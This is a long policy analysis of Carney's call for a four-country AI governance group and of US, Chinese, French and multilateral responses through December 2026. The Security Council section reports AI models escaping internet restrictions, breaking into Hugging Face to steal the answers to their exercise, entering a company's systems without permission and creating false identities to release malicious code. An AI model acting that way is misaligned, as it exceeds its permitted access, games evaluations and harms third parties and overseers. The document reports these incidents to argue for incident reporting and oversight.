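### The argument against international bodies

The administration's second argument is about who would be in charge. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gives the reasons behind Kratsios's speeches, says that many international efforts to govern AI promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China has growing influence over them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration would rather have as much of the world as possible use American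 chips, models and software, so that American practice becomes the standard without negotiation.

Some of these complaints apply more strongly to Carney's group than to the UN. China would be one of four members instead of one of 193. France is subject to the EU's AI Act, which is the kind of regulation the Action Plan objects to. But the other three countries couldn't meaningfully outvote the United States, because an agreement without it would leave out the leading developers.

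The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, replied to the general argument at the Security Council. He compared AI with atomic energy and said that the international community must regulate it "to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst". The comparison is awkward for Washington, because an American president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in a speech to the General Assembly in 1953. The agency opened four years later and did not end the United States' nuclear lead. But its inspectors mainly try to stop other countries from building bombs, and they cannot inspect the American arsenal. Washington might like an AI agency on those terms, but such an agency would do little for the safety of the strongest models, many of which are American.

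Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, replied more directly, saying that the heads of the AI companies were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster". Kratsios was defending American companies from international limits at the same meeting where two of the biggest asked for such limits. According to Xinhua, Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. Carney suggested similar measures in Shenzhen two months later.

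Not all of the American industry agrees. Nvidia plainly doesn't, and common standards might hurt smaller developers more than they would hurt OpenAI. But the administration can't easily claim to speak for the companies that would have to follow the rules.

Kratsios also said that the United States wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology", according to Borenstein and Peltz. The difficulty for Canada and France was the June order that had cut them off from Anthropic's newest models. A country that builds its hospitals and banks around American AI has to trust Washington not to issue another such order, and has to accept whatever level of safety American companies and officials consider good enough. Other governments will therefore have more reason to want a say in how American models are tested if the export policy succeeds.

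Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, criticized both sides of the UN debate. He told AP that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had turned the problem into a science-fiction film and that Trump had turned it into "a nonissue". Hoffmann thinks the useful question is which mechanisms would keep powerful systems under control.

### What the government does in practice

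On that question, the US government already does a good deal of what Carney seems to want, provided that it can do it alone.

The US government tests AI models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the department renamed it but kept its work. It tests American models by agreement with their developers. It has also been able to test Chinese models without such agreements because their developers had published the weights. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were weaker than the leading American ones and easier for an attacker to hijack. A four-country group might share security findings like these, though the center presented them as a reason to prefer American AI.

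Trump issued his own broad executive order on AI in June 2026, more than 16 months after he revoked President Biden's. That same month, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models as part of the settlement that ended the export controls. Washington can therefore examine at least one leading company's systems before their public release. It has no obligation to share the results with anyone else, which is a difficulty for Carney.

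The administration is also willing to work with other countries when it considers this useful. American regulators helped write the FSB's guidance on AI in finance. Before Xi's visit, Bessent said that the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The subject is similar to Carney's idea of sharing lessons from incidents, but the talks did not include France or Canada.

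#### The bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Trump. By 4 December 2026 they had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

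| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

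The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is close to what Amodei asked for in his essay. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

Any of the three would remove one of the main practical obstacles to Carney's idea, the lack of a US regulator for an international board to work with. The MONITOR Act would help most with models whose weights anyone can download, because it would apply before release.

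The sponsors have little chance of success in the short term. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so they will probably have to start again. Trump could also veto a bill, which would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law. A law that required companies to get permission before releasing a model would almost certainly count as robust regulation.

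### Did the trade dispute cost Carney a hearing?

Carney made his call during a trade war with the United States, the country whose cooperation mattered most. The Irish Times' *Macron and Carney announce closer France-Canada ties amid Trump tensions* (2026) treats the trade war as the background to the visit. France's relations with Washington were also strained, according to Channel NewsAsia's *France's Macron, Canada's Carney announce closer ties* (2026), and Trump was threatening sanctions over Canada's move towards the EU.

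Trade and technology rules are also hard to separate in relations between Canada and the United States. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks because Canada was about to collect a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed. Canadian officials who proposed binding rules for AI companies would have to expect the same treatment, because nearly all the companies affected would be American.

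Even so, the dispute probably made little difference to the outcome. Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in front of all the countries present in New Delhi. When Britain asked for a single set of global standards in September, Washington turned it down, as it did everyone else.

China has a larger trade conflict with the United States than Canada does, and is also its rival in AI. Yet Xi got a state visit, and American officials talked to the Chinese about AI incidents. Washington was willing to discuss AI with a government it was fighting over trade if that government had something the United States needed. China has models nearly as good as the best American ones, and an agreement to limit the dangers of AI would achieve little without China.

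Canada has excellent researchers and one company that trains large models. Better relations might have got Carney a polite reply and perhaps a meeting between officials, but they wouldn't have given him anything to bargain with. He could still reach Trump when he wanted to, and the two had discussed AI, among other subjects, at Évian in June.

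## How did Beijing respond?

China doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Carney's call. On 15 September, five days before Carney spoke, a foreign ministry spokesperson answered a question about American technology executives by rejecting the idea that a few countries could govern AI by themselves. That statement circulated after Carney's call and can be mistaken for a rebuff.

Chinese officials were discussing AI with the United States around the weekend of Carney's call. By the end of the following week, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Carney met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in November. The Canadian summary of that meeting includes an agreement to cooperate more on governing AI, but the Chinese summary does not.

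### The statement of 15 September

Sputnik ended its commentary on Carney's four-country proposal with the ministry's statement. It introduced the statement with the word 此前 ("earlier") and did not call it a reply to Carney, though the placement makes it look like one. The ministry said that AI needs a global framework that all countries help to build, that individual countries or companies can hardly find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

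At the ministry's daily press briefing on Tuesday 15 September, a reporter asked the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about recent calls from American technology leaders to slow AI down and how China judged the risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published his essay three days before. Guo's answer, as reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), matches Sputnik's quotation point for point.

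In Xinhua's English version, "no single country or enterprise" can solve the problem on its own, which is not an objection to four countries acting together. Sputnik's Chinese version uses 个别国家或企业, where 个别 can mean "individual" or "a very few", so a Chinese reader could take the sentence as a criticism of any small group. The ministry may therefore have had an objection to Carney's idea ready before he proposed it.

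Guo or a colleague could have answered a question about Carney at another briefing without the news agencies noticing. But when Sputnik's Beijing bureau wanted a Chinese position on the subject nine days after Carney's call, it used the older statement. It would presumably have preferred a direct reply if it had known of one.

In the same days, the ministry was commenting on AI diplomacy with Washington. On 28 September, China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for AI, according to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). A day later, a spokesperson said that China was willing to keep up the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

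### China's own programme

China already had plans for governing AI, and their starting point differs from Carney's worry that the strongest systems might be unsafe. Chinese officials talk about safety too, but they give at least as much weight to the fact that some countries have hardly any AI.

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, arguing that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, backed by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Two months later China launched the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which offers those countries training and technical help.

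The broadest document is the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, for example through more data centres, shared data, open-source models and wider use by governments. Its point on safety calls for risk testing, information sharing about threats, and emergency arrangements. These measures are close to what Carney suggested in Shenzhen in November 2026, so a Canadian negotiator could present half of his idea to Beijing as something China had already asked for.

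At the same conference in Shanghai, the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. It was apparently still a proposal on 5 June 2026, when Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, said only that China had announced an "initiative" for it. The Communist Party tabloid Global Times published her remarks in *‘AI should not be owned by major countries’* (2026). On 8 September she said that China had established the organisation, according to the tabloid's *China to work with all parties to ensure Al delivers sustainable value* (2026).

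The organisation seems to have formed over the summer, most likely around the World AI Conference that Shanghai was due to host in July. Its importance depends on which other countries joined and what they agreed to do.

Mao said the body was meant to make AI technology and services more accessible and to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, develop AI in ways that suit them. Pursuing these development goals would not require a company to test a model or a government to hold one back.

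She was speaking about a workshop at Peking University, where representatives of 37 countries spent the week of 7 September learning about AI. At the opening, the assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, warned that AI could deepen inequality, "making the rich richer and the strong stronger". He also warned against letting "individual countries and a handful of enterprises" monopolise it.

A government with no AI developer and few data centres has good reasons to like this programme. It cannot make American or Chinese laboratories test their models properly, but it can send engineers to a course in Beijing, and its universities can download open-weight Chinese models and run them on their own computers. It also has a vote at the UN, which is one reason China wants the UN to be the main channel.

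### Would China join a group of four?

Carney's list of four leading countries fits this programme badly. Mao said in June that "AI should not be owned by major countries," and China is the only one of the four that still calls itself a developing country. If Beijing joined, it would have to explain to the 37 governments at its workshop why they were learning about AI while it wrote the rules with three rich Western countries.

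China would also be outnumbered. The United States, France and Canada all belong to the G7 and NATO, and Chinese diplomats have complained for years about Western "small circles" that claim to speak for everyone. France was not offering China much business in return, either. Sputnik reported that Macron called at the UN in September for AI infrastructure independent of both the United States and China.

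Even so, China can't be objecting to small groups as such, because its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a more exclusive one than any Carney proposed. On 23 October, Wang told two American visitors that China and the United States had "both the capability and the responsibility" to develop and govern AI together. He wanted the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

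Wang could answer that discussing rules is different from imposing them, and that the UN would still have to approve the result. China has worked this way before. It was one of six powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, and the Security Council endorsed it six days later. In January 2022 it joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Both groups were small because they included only countries with the relevant weapons or influence.

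All four countries Carney named also backed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries endorsed at a British summit in November 2023. The declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. It committed its signatories to little, but China was willing to sign it alongside the United States.

China could probably accept a four-country group that dealt with accidents and dangerous misuse, did not call its members the leaders of AI, and sent its drafts to the UN. It might also ask the United States to ease its limits on chip exports, which Washington would be very reluctant to discuss in a meeting about safety. Beijing would find it hardest to endorse the claim, in Sputnik's version of Carney's sentence, that "only four countries" are at the forefront.

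A more awkward problem for Carney is that China doesn't need Canada or France. It can already talk to the United States directly, and neither country builds models that Chinese officials have much reason to fear. Canada and France could help by keeping a channel open when Washington and Beijing stop talking. If they supplied testers, Chinese officials might see them as acting for the United States.

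### The Carney–Xi meeting

Carney and Xi met in Shenzhen on the morning of 17 November, ahead of the APEC summit, and each government published its own account. EconoTimes reported on the AI portion of the Canadian readout. The Chinese readout is on 央视网, the website of China's state broadcaster, under the title *习近平会见加拿大总理卡尼* ("Xi Jinping meets Canadian Prime Minister Carney", 2026).

| | Canadian readout | Chinese readout |
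|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Both leaders recognised AI's potential and its risks | No mention |
| Governing AI | They would strengthen cooperation on global AI governance | No mention |
| AI in any other context | They backed safe and responsible development through international cooperation and dialogue | Once, in a list of subjects on which Carney wanted closer cooperation |
| Body or timetable for AI | None | None |

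Xi suggested four ways to improve relations with Canada: more political trust, more business in old and new industries, more exchanges between ordinary people, and closer coordination in support of the UN and the world trading system. He named e-commerce and the digital economy among the new industries, and science and technology among the subjects for exchanges, but did not name AI.

In the Chinese version, it was Carney who brought up AI, saying that Canada wanted to work more closely with China on trade, investment, new energy, farm products, AI and tourism. AI appears in that list as a business opportunity rather than a danger that the two governments need to control.

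On 16 November, the day before the meeting, Mao Ning had called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), so reluctance to discuss the subject can't explain the omission. Chinese officials may have thought AI took up too little of the conversation to include. They may also have preferred not to show Xi agreeing to a Canadian idea when China had just founded an organisation of its own.

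Alternatively, the two texts may describe the same exchange, though only someone who was in the room could confirm this. Xi's last suggestion was that the two countries defend the UN's authority and help build a "more just and reasonable" system of global governance. Guo had used nearly the same words about AI in September. If Carney spoke about AI and Xi replied with this general formula, Canadian officials could honestly have recorded an agreement on AI governance, and Chinese officials could honestly have left AI out.

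Only Canada has published the agreement, which does not require anyone to do anything. The Chinese readout does not mention the "model" that Carney said he had shared with Xi.

Trade was a more pressing matter than AI for Canada and China. *Xi and Carney call for deeper ties as Canada looks beyond US*, an AP report (Castillo, 2026), covers the meeting without mentioning AI. In January Canada had cut its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 100% to 6.1%, for up to 49,000 cars a year at first, and China had agreed to lower its tariffs on Canadian farm goods such as canola. The day before he met Xi, Carney said that Canada could turn to Chinese carmakers if its talks with Trump failed to preserve a North American car industry. With that much at stake in trade, Carney was unlikely to press Xi hard on AI, and Xi had little reason to offer him more than general support.

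### The talks with Washington

The United States and China had held one formal round of government talks on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and neither side announced any results. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The subject came up again in the week of Carney's call, when Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's state visit. The Chinese side called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), published on 21 September. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spent part of the meetings, held on 19 and 20 September, on the channel for AI incidents. The talks had already started when Carney said on Saint-Pierre that the four countries had to work together.

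At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump resisted limits on it, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments nevertheless reached an agreement that set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

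The American account is the same in substance but differs on terminology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, however, used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report and its account of Wang's remarks in October.

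A more serious gap is that nobody has explained what the channel is for. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent from a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, Beijing might regard this as a crime for the police, an embarrassment to keep quiet, or an incident to report within the hour. Unless the two sides settle such cases in advance, officials will have to decide during the emergency, when they have the most reason to conceal what happened.

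Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had said by 11 November that the new dialogue had begun. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. They again disagreed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

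In private they seem to have got a little further. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which carries both quotations, concluded that the two sides still had no effective framework.

Bessent described a more definite understanding about weapons. He told CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes both statements, which differ in scope. A rule about every military decision would cover a warship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor might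 be too slow, while a rule about major actions would forbid an AI system to start a war but would not cover the gun.

The narrower promise is easier to keep and still goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But neither side had explained by 28 November how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Compliance would also be very hard to check. An inspector could not tell from examining a drone whether a person had approved its last attack, because the same drone can fly with or without a human operator.

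The United States and China, the two countries Carney's idea depends on, were now discussing AI risks without Canada and France. If a Chinese model caused damage in Toronto, Canadian officials would not be part of that channel and would have to hope that the Americans passed the warning on.

### Can other governments trust China's offers?

China's proposals serve its own interests, which is the most obvious reason to doubt them. Wider access to AI means more customers for Chinese models and equipment, and more governments that owe Beijing a favour. Liu's complaint about countries that monopolise AI is also an argument against American chip controls, which Washington tightened again on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. The United States promotes its own technology abroad for similar reasons, so self-interest alone doesn't make the Chinese offer worse than the American one. But it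 does make a call for "inclusive" AI weak evidence of how carefully China will control its strongest models.

Some Americans also suspect that China wants safety talks to slow the United States down while China catches up. Guo's answer on 15 September doesn't fit this theory very well. American executives had just called for a slowdown, and a government that mainly wanted one could have welcomed their call. Guo instead said that China put equal emphasis on development and security. He may not have welcomed the call because a joint slowdown would have applied to Chinese companies too.

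China's record on "human control" gives better grounds for doubt. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but their definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would have barely restricted China. In Seoul in 2024, China declined to endorse a declaration on responsible military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

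Beijing has also let crisis channels fail when they were most needed. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could also suspend an AI channel that grew out of trade consultations if the tariff truce collapses. AsiaOne reported that Trump and Xi would apparently decide the fate of the truce at their next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

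American officials don't treat China as a trusted partner either. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

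But Kreps's first point is also the best reason to take China seriously. A pandemic created with the help of AI, or an AI agent that spread through the world's computer networks, would do enormous damage in China no matter who had built the system. The Communist Party has another reason to worry, because it has spent decades making sure that nothing powerful in China operates outside its control.

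China has also done some work on AI safety at home that it didn't need to do for show. On Monday 14 September, while Trump was calling the danger from AI a hoax, the Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, two years after the first. It updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative countermeasures. Recommendations are weaker than law, but officials who keep revising a list of AI risks probably believe that some of them are real.

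Analysts quoted in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) after the September summit thought the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the tariff truce or China's promise to buy American coal. That is plausible, because the channel requires little of either government and could be useful even if they distrust each other. If China warned of a flaw in widely used software, American engineers could check whether the flaw was real, so the warning would be useful whatever Beijing's motives for sending it. A Chinese promise not to train a dangerous model would be much less useful, because nobody outside China could check whether it was being kept.

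## What had come of the call by December 2026?

The four governments Carney named do not seem to have met as a group to discuss AI by early December 2026, and nothing suggests that anyone invited them to. Canada and France worked with other partners instead. The most substantial result was the Paris Call for AI safety and security of 9 November, which both countries signed along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

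The official texts and press reports on these steps do not attribute any of them to the meeting on Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon. The only direct link is loose. According to the Canadian readout, Carney and Macron would continue their discussions at the UN within days, but it did not name a subject.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Canada and France | United States and China | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Joint statement at the UN | Canada signed; France was not on the first list | Neither was on the first list | Finland and Norway, with contacts under way by 16 September |
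| 23 September | Security Council meeting on AI | France convened it; Canada had no seat | Both have permanent seats | AI accidents in the summer |
| 25 September | Proposal for an international organisation | Macron alone | Neither | A speech beside the pope |
| Reported 1 November | Access to EU-funded supercomputers | Canada, with the EU | Neither | No link to 20 September reported |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Both signed | The US treasury secretary took part, but neither government signed | The G7, UN and earlier AI summits |
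| 2 December | European research initiative, EFAI | France, with European partners | Neither | No link to 20 September reported |

### The joint statement at the United Nations

Within a day of his own call, Carney signed a joint statement that made a more detailed demand. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) dates the statement to Tuesday 22 September, the day of Trump's speech, but the Finnish president's office published the text and its signatories on Monday 21 September, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

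The first list has 22 names, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. France's absence from the first list is surprising, given what Macron said later that week. His government may have been focused on its own Security Council meeting. In November it signed a text that credits the statement with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

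The leaders wanted companies to write transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crosses "capability thresholds". One such threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help.

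This institution is closer to Carney's global technology stability body than to anything he proposed on the islands. But signing the statement commits a government to very little. The leaders call for mandatory testing but don't promise to pass the laws it would require, and they ask only for the institution to be explored.

Carney had probably agreed to the text before he landed on Saint-Pierre, since 22 leaders rarely approve one overnight. By 16 September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with foreign colleagues about AI, according to *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (Digi.no, 2026). Støre argued that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) credits the initiative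 to Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb.

On 20 September, Carney placed Canada among the four countries at the forefront of AI. Three days later, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, told reporters that he had met his foreign counterparts after Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board, so Carney was promoting that idea privately by then. Solomon said Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for regulation on AI safety and reliability. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, BNN Bloomberg reported, he turned to what it was doing at home.

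Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from AI, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN for pacing and coordination. But he thought the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

The UN already had some practical proposals. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and her co-author, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, recalled that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance had brought together 170 countries in Geneva in July. They proposed that the UN's scientific panel formally feed its findings into the dialogue before its next session in May 2027. They wanted a common safety baseline built from existing standards, and a fund to help poorer countries attend. These steps are small, but any of them could go ahead without a new institution.

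### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council met on AI on Wednesday 23 September. Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave his account of the meeting on 30 October in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay for the French journal Le Grand Continent.

Barrot called the meeting because of a series of accidents, not because of anything Carney had said. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they had been given. In other incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and created false identities in an attempt to release malicious code. Anthropic had also believed that its models had no internet access.

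Barrot pointed out that both companies had promised to make their models more secure, and he thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident. He therefore summoned the heads of both companies, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, along with Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman came in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video.

The meeting was more useful than a general debate about AI because the three executives represented the two developers involved and one of the victims. Barrot's argument for incident reporting is also hard to rebut, because a government that learns about accidents only when companies choose to disclose them can't tell whether such accidents are becoming more common.

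He called the meeting the first stage of an international regulatory effort that would take time but was "irreversible". That is optimistic. The Council is the only body discussed here that can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. The United States used the meeting to reject new global governance, and the meeting does not seem to have produced a resolution.

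Yoshua Bengio, one of the three researchers on whom Canada bases much of its claim to leadership in AI, addressed a UN council that week, according to BNN Bloomberg's headline of 23 September. He almost certainly spoke to the Security Council at this meeting. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, supported by many governments, of AI's risks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to design safer AI. He does not speak for the Canadian government, but his appearance added a Canadian to a meeting that included the other three governments on Carney's list.

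### Macron's international organisation

When he received Pope Leo XIV at the Élysée Palace in Paris on Friday 25 September, Macron argued for setting up an institution. In the UN statement, the leaders in New York had only asked countries to explore one.

His reasons were that the most capable models must not end up in a few hands that would decide for all of humanity, and that people must not lose control of AI as it advances. "Artificial intelligence must be a servant and not a master," he said in a speech that AFP reported through Noovo Info. The report mentions no members, powers, budget or timetable for the organisation, so nobody had to commit to anything.

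The first reason is somewhat at odds with Carney's call, because a group of the four countries that supposedly lead in AI would also put decisions for everyone else in a few hands. Macron may have been thinking of companies more than governments, but most countries outside the group would probably object to either deciding for them.

Two of Macron's opponents on the French left responded to the idea. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, said that Macron had "made the right choice" and compared the idea with proposals from the pope, China and more than 20 countries. Olivier Faure, the leader of the Socialist Party, suggested a yearly meeting of leaders and experts, like the UN climate talks. He also wanted a French public authority to test AI systems before they go on sale, as the medicines agency does with drugs.

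Their reactions mattered because Macron could not stand in that election. Negotiating a new international organisation would almost certainly take longer than the few months he had left in office, so his successor would have to support it too.

### European supercomputers for Canadian researchers

The Canadian government obtained something more tangible from the EU. Canadian researchers and start-ups gained access to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to the other supercomputers the EU helps pay for, according to Loupia (*Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs*, 1 November 2026).

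AP had expected Carney and Macron to discuss supercomputing on Saint-Pierre, but the readout did not mention it. Loupia presents access to the European supercomputers as an arrangement between Ottawa and Brussels. France is involved as one of the countries that share the cost of the machines.

The agreement helps with one of Canada's two worries, its dependence on American suppliers. A Toronto start-up could train a medium-sized model in Germany without renting an American company's servers, and university researchers could run large tests they could not afford at commercial prices. The agreement does nothing to make the strongest models safer, although some of those researchers may study safety.

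Loupia also pointed out that Europe and Canada together would still not catch up with the giant computing centres in the United States. Jupiter has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. That is about 0.14% of the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI estimates at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, and Canadians will have to share the machine with scientists from all over Europe. The chips are also American, so Europe and Canada still depend on the United States for hardware.

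### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that it was part of an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers. About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, including Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

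According to press reports, the signatories of the resulting declaration included six countries and ten companies. The list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) confirms those numbers. However, the Dutch government published a different list the next day in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

| Signatories | Canadian list | Dutch list |
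|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI and Domyn | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri | None listed |

The extra governments probably joined later, since the declaration was still open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page. It is unclear why Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is missing from the Dutch list. The safest count is therefore six governments and ten companies at first, and nine governments by 10 November.

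All but one of the original six governments, France, had also signed the September statement at the UN. Most of the other countries that signed it, including Germany, Spain and Singapore, are on neither list for the Paris Call, and the European Commission isn't either.

The companies that signed include OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the strongest models, and Cohere and Mistral, the Canadian and French companies that train large models. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google, Meta and China did not sign. No Chinese developer appears on either list. Any common standard based on these signatures would leave out some of the world's most capable models.

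### The three commitments

#### Testing

The signatories first promise a common framework, with shared standards and tools, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control.

They plan to build on the international network of government testing institutes, which includes the United States but not China, so American testers could contribute to the methods even though their government did not sign.

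The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository "could encompass" testing tools, risk assessments and procedures for red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. A shared format would help smaller governments a great deal, because two companies can now both report that a model resists misuse after asking it completely different questions.

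#### Responsibility

The second commitment begins with the signatories' promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", the strongest language in the declaration. The promise covers only standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised. Those authorities would oversee the developers, with help from independent evaluators.

That condition makes the promise much weaker. The United States has no binding federal standard for frontier models, and Canada has no regulator for them, so OpenAI could comply strictly in both countries without changing anything. In France, the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, so the declaration adds little there.

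In the declaration, governments also "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. If an American model shut down a hospital in Montreal, for example, such laws would determine whether the patients could sue the developer, the hospital or the company that installed the system. The declaration raises the question of responsibility but does not answer it.

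Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which lets a company decide that what it already does is enough.

They also commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This is a real addition because most AI rules apply only when a company releases a model, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. The words "within their control" limit the commitment. Mistral can stop a model running on its own servers, but not the copies of its open-weight models that other people have downloaded.

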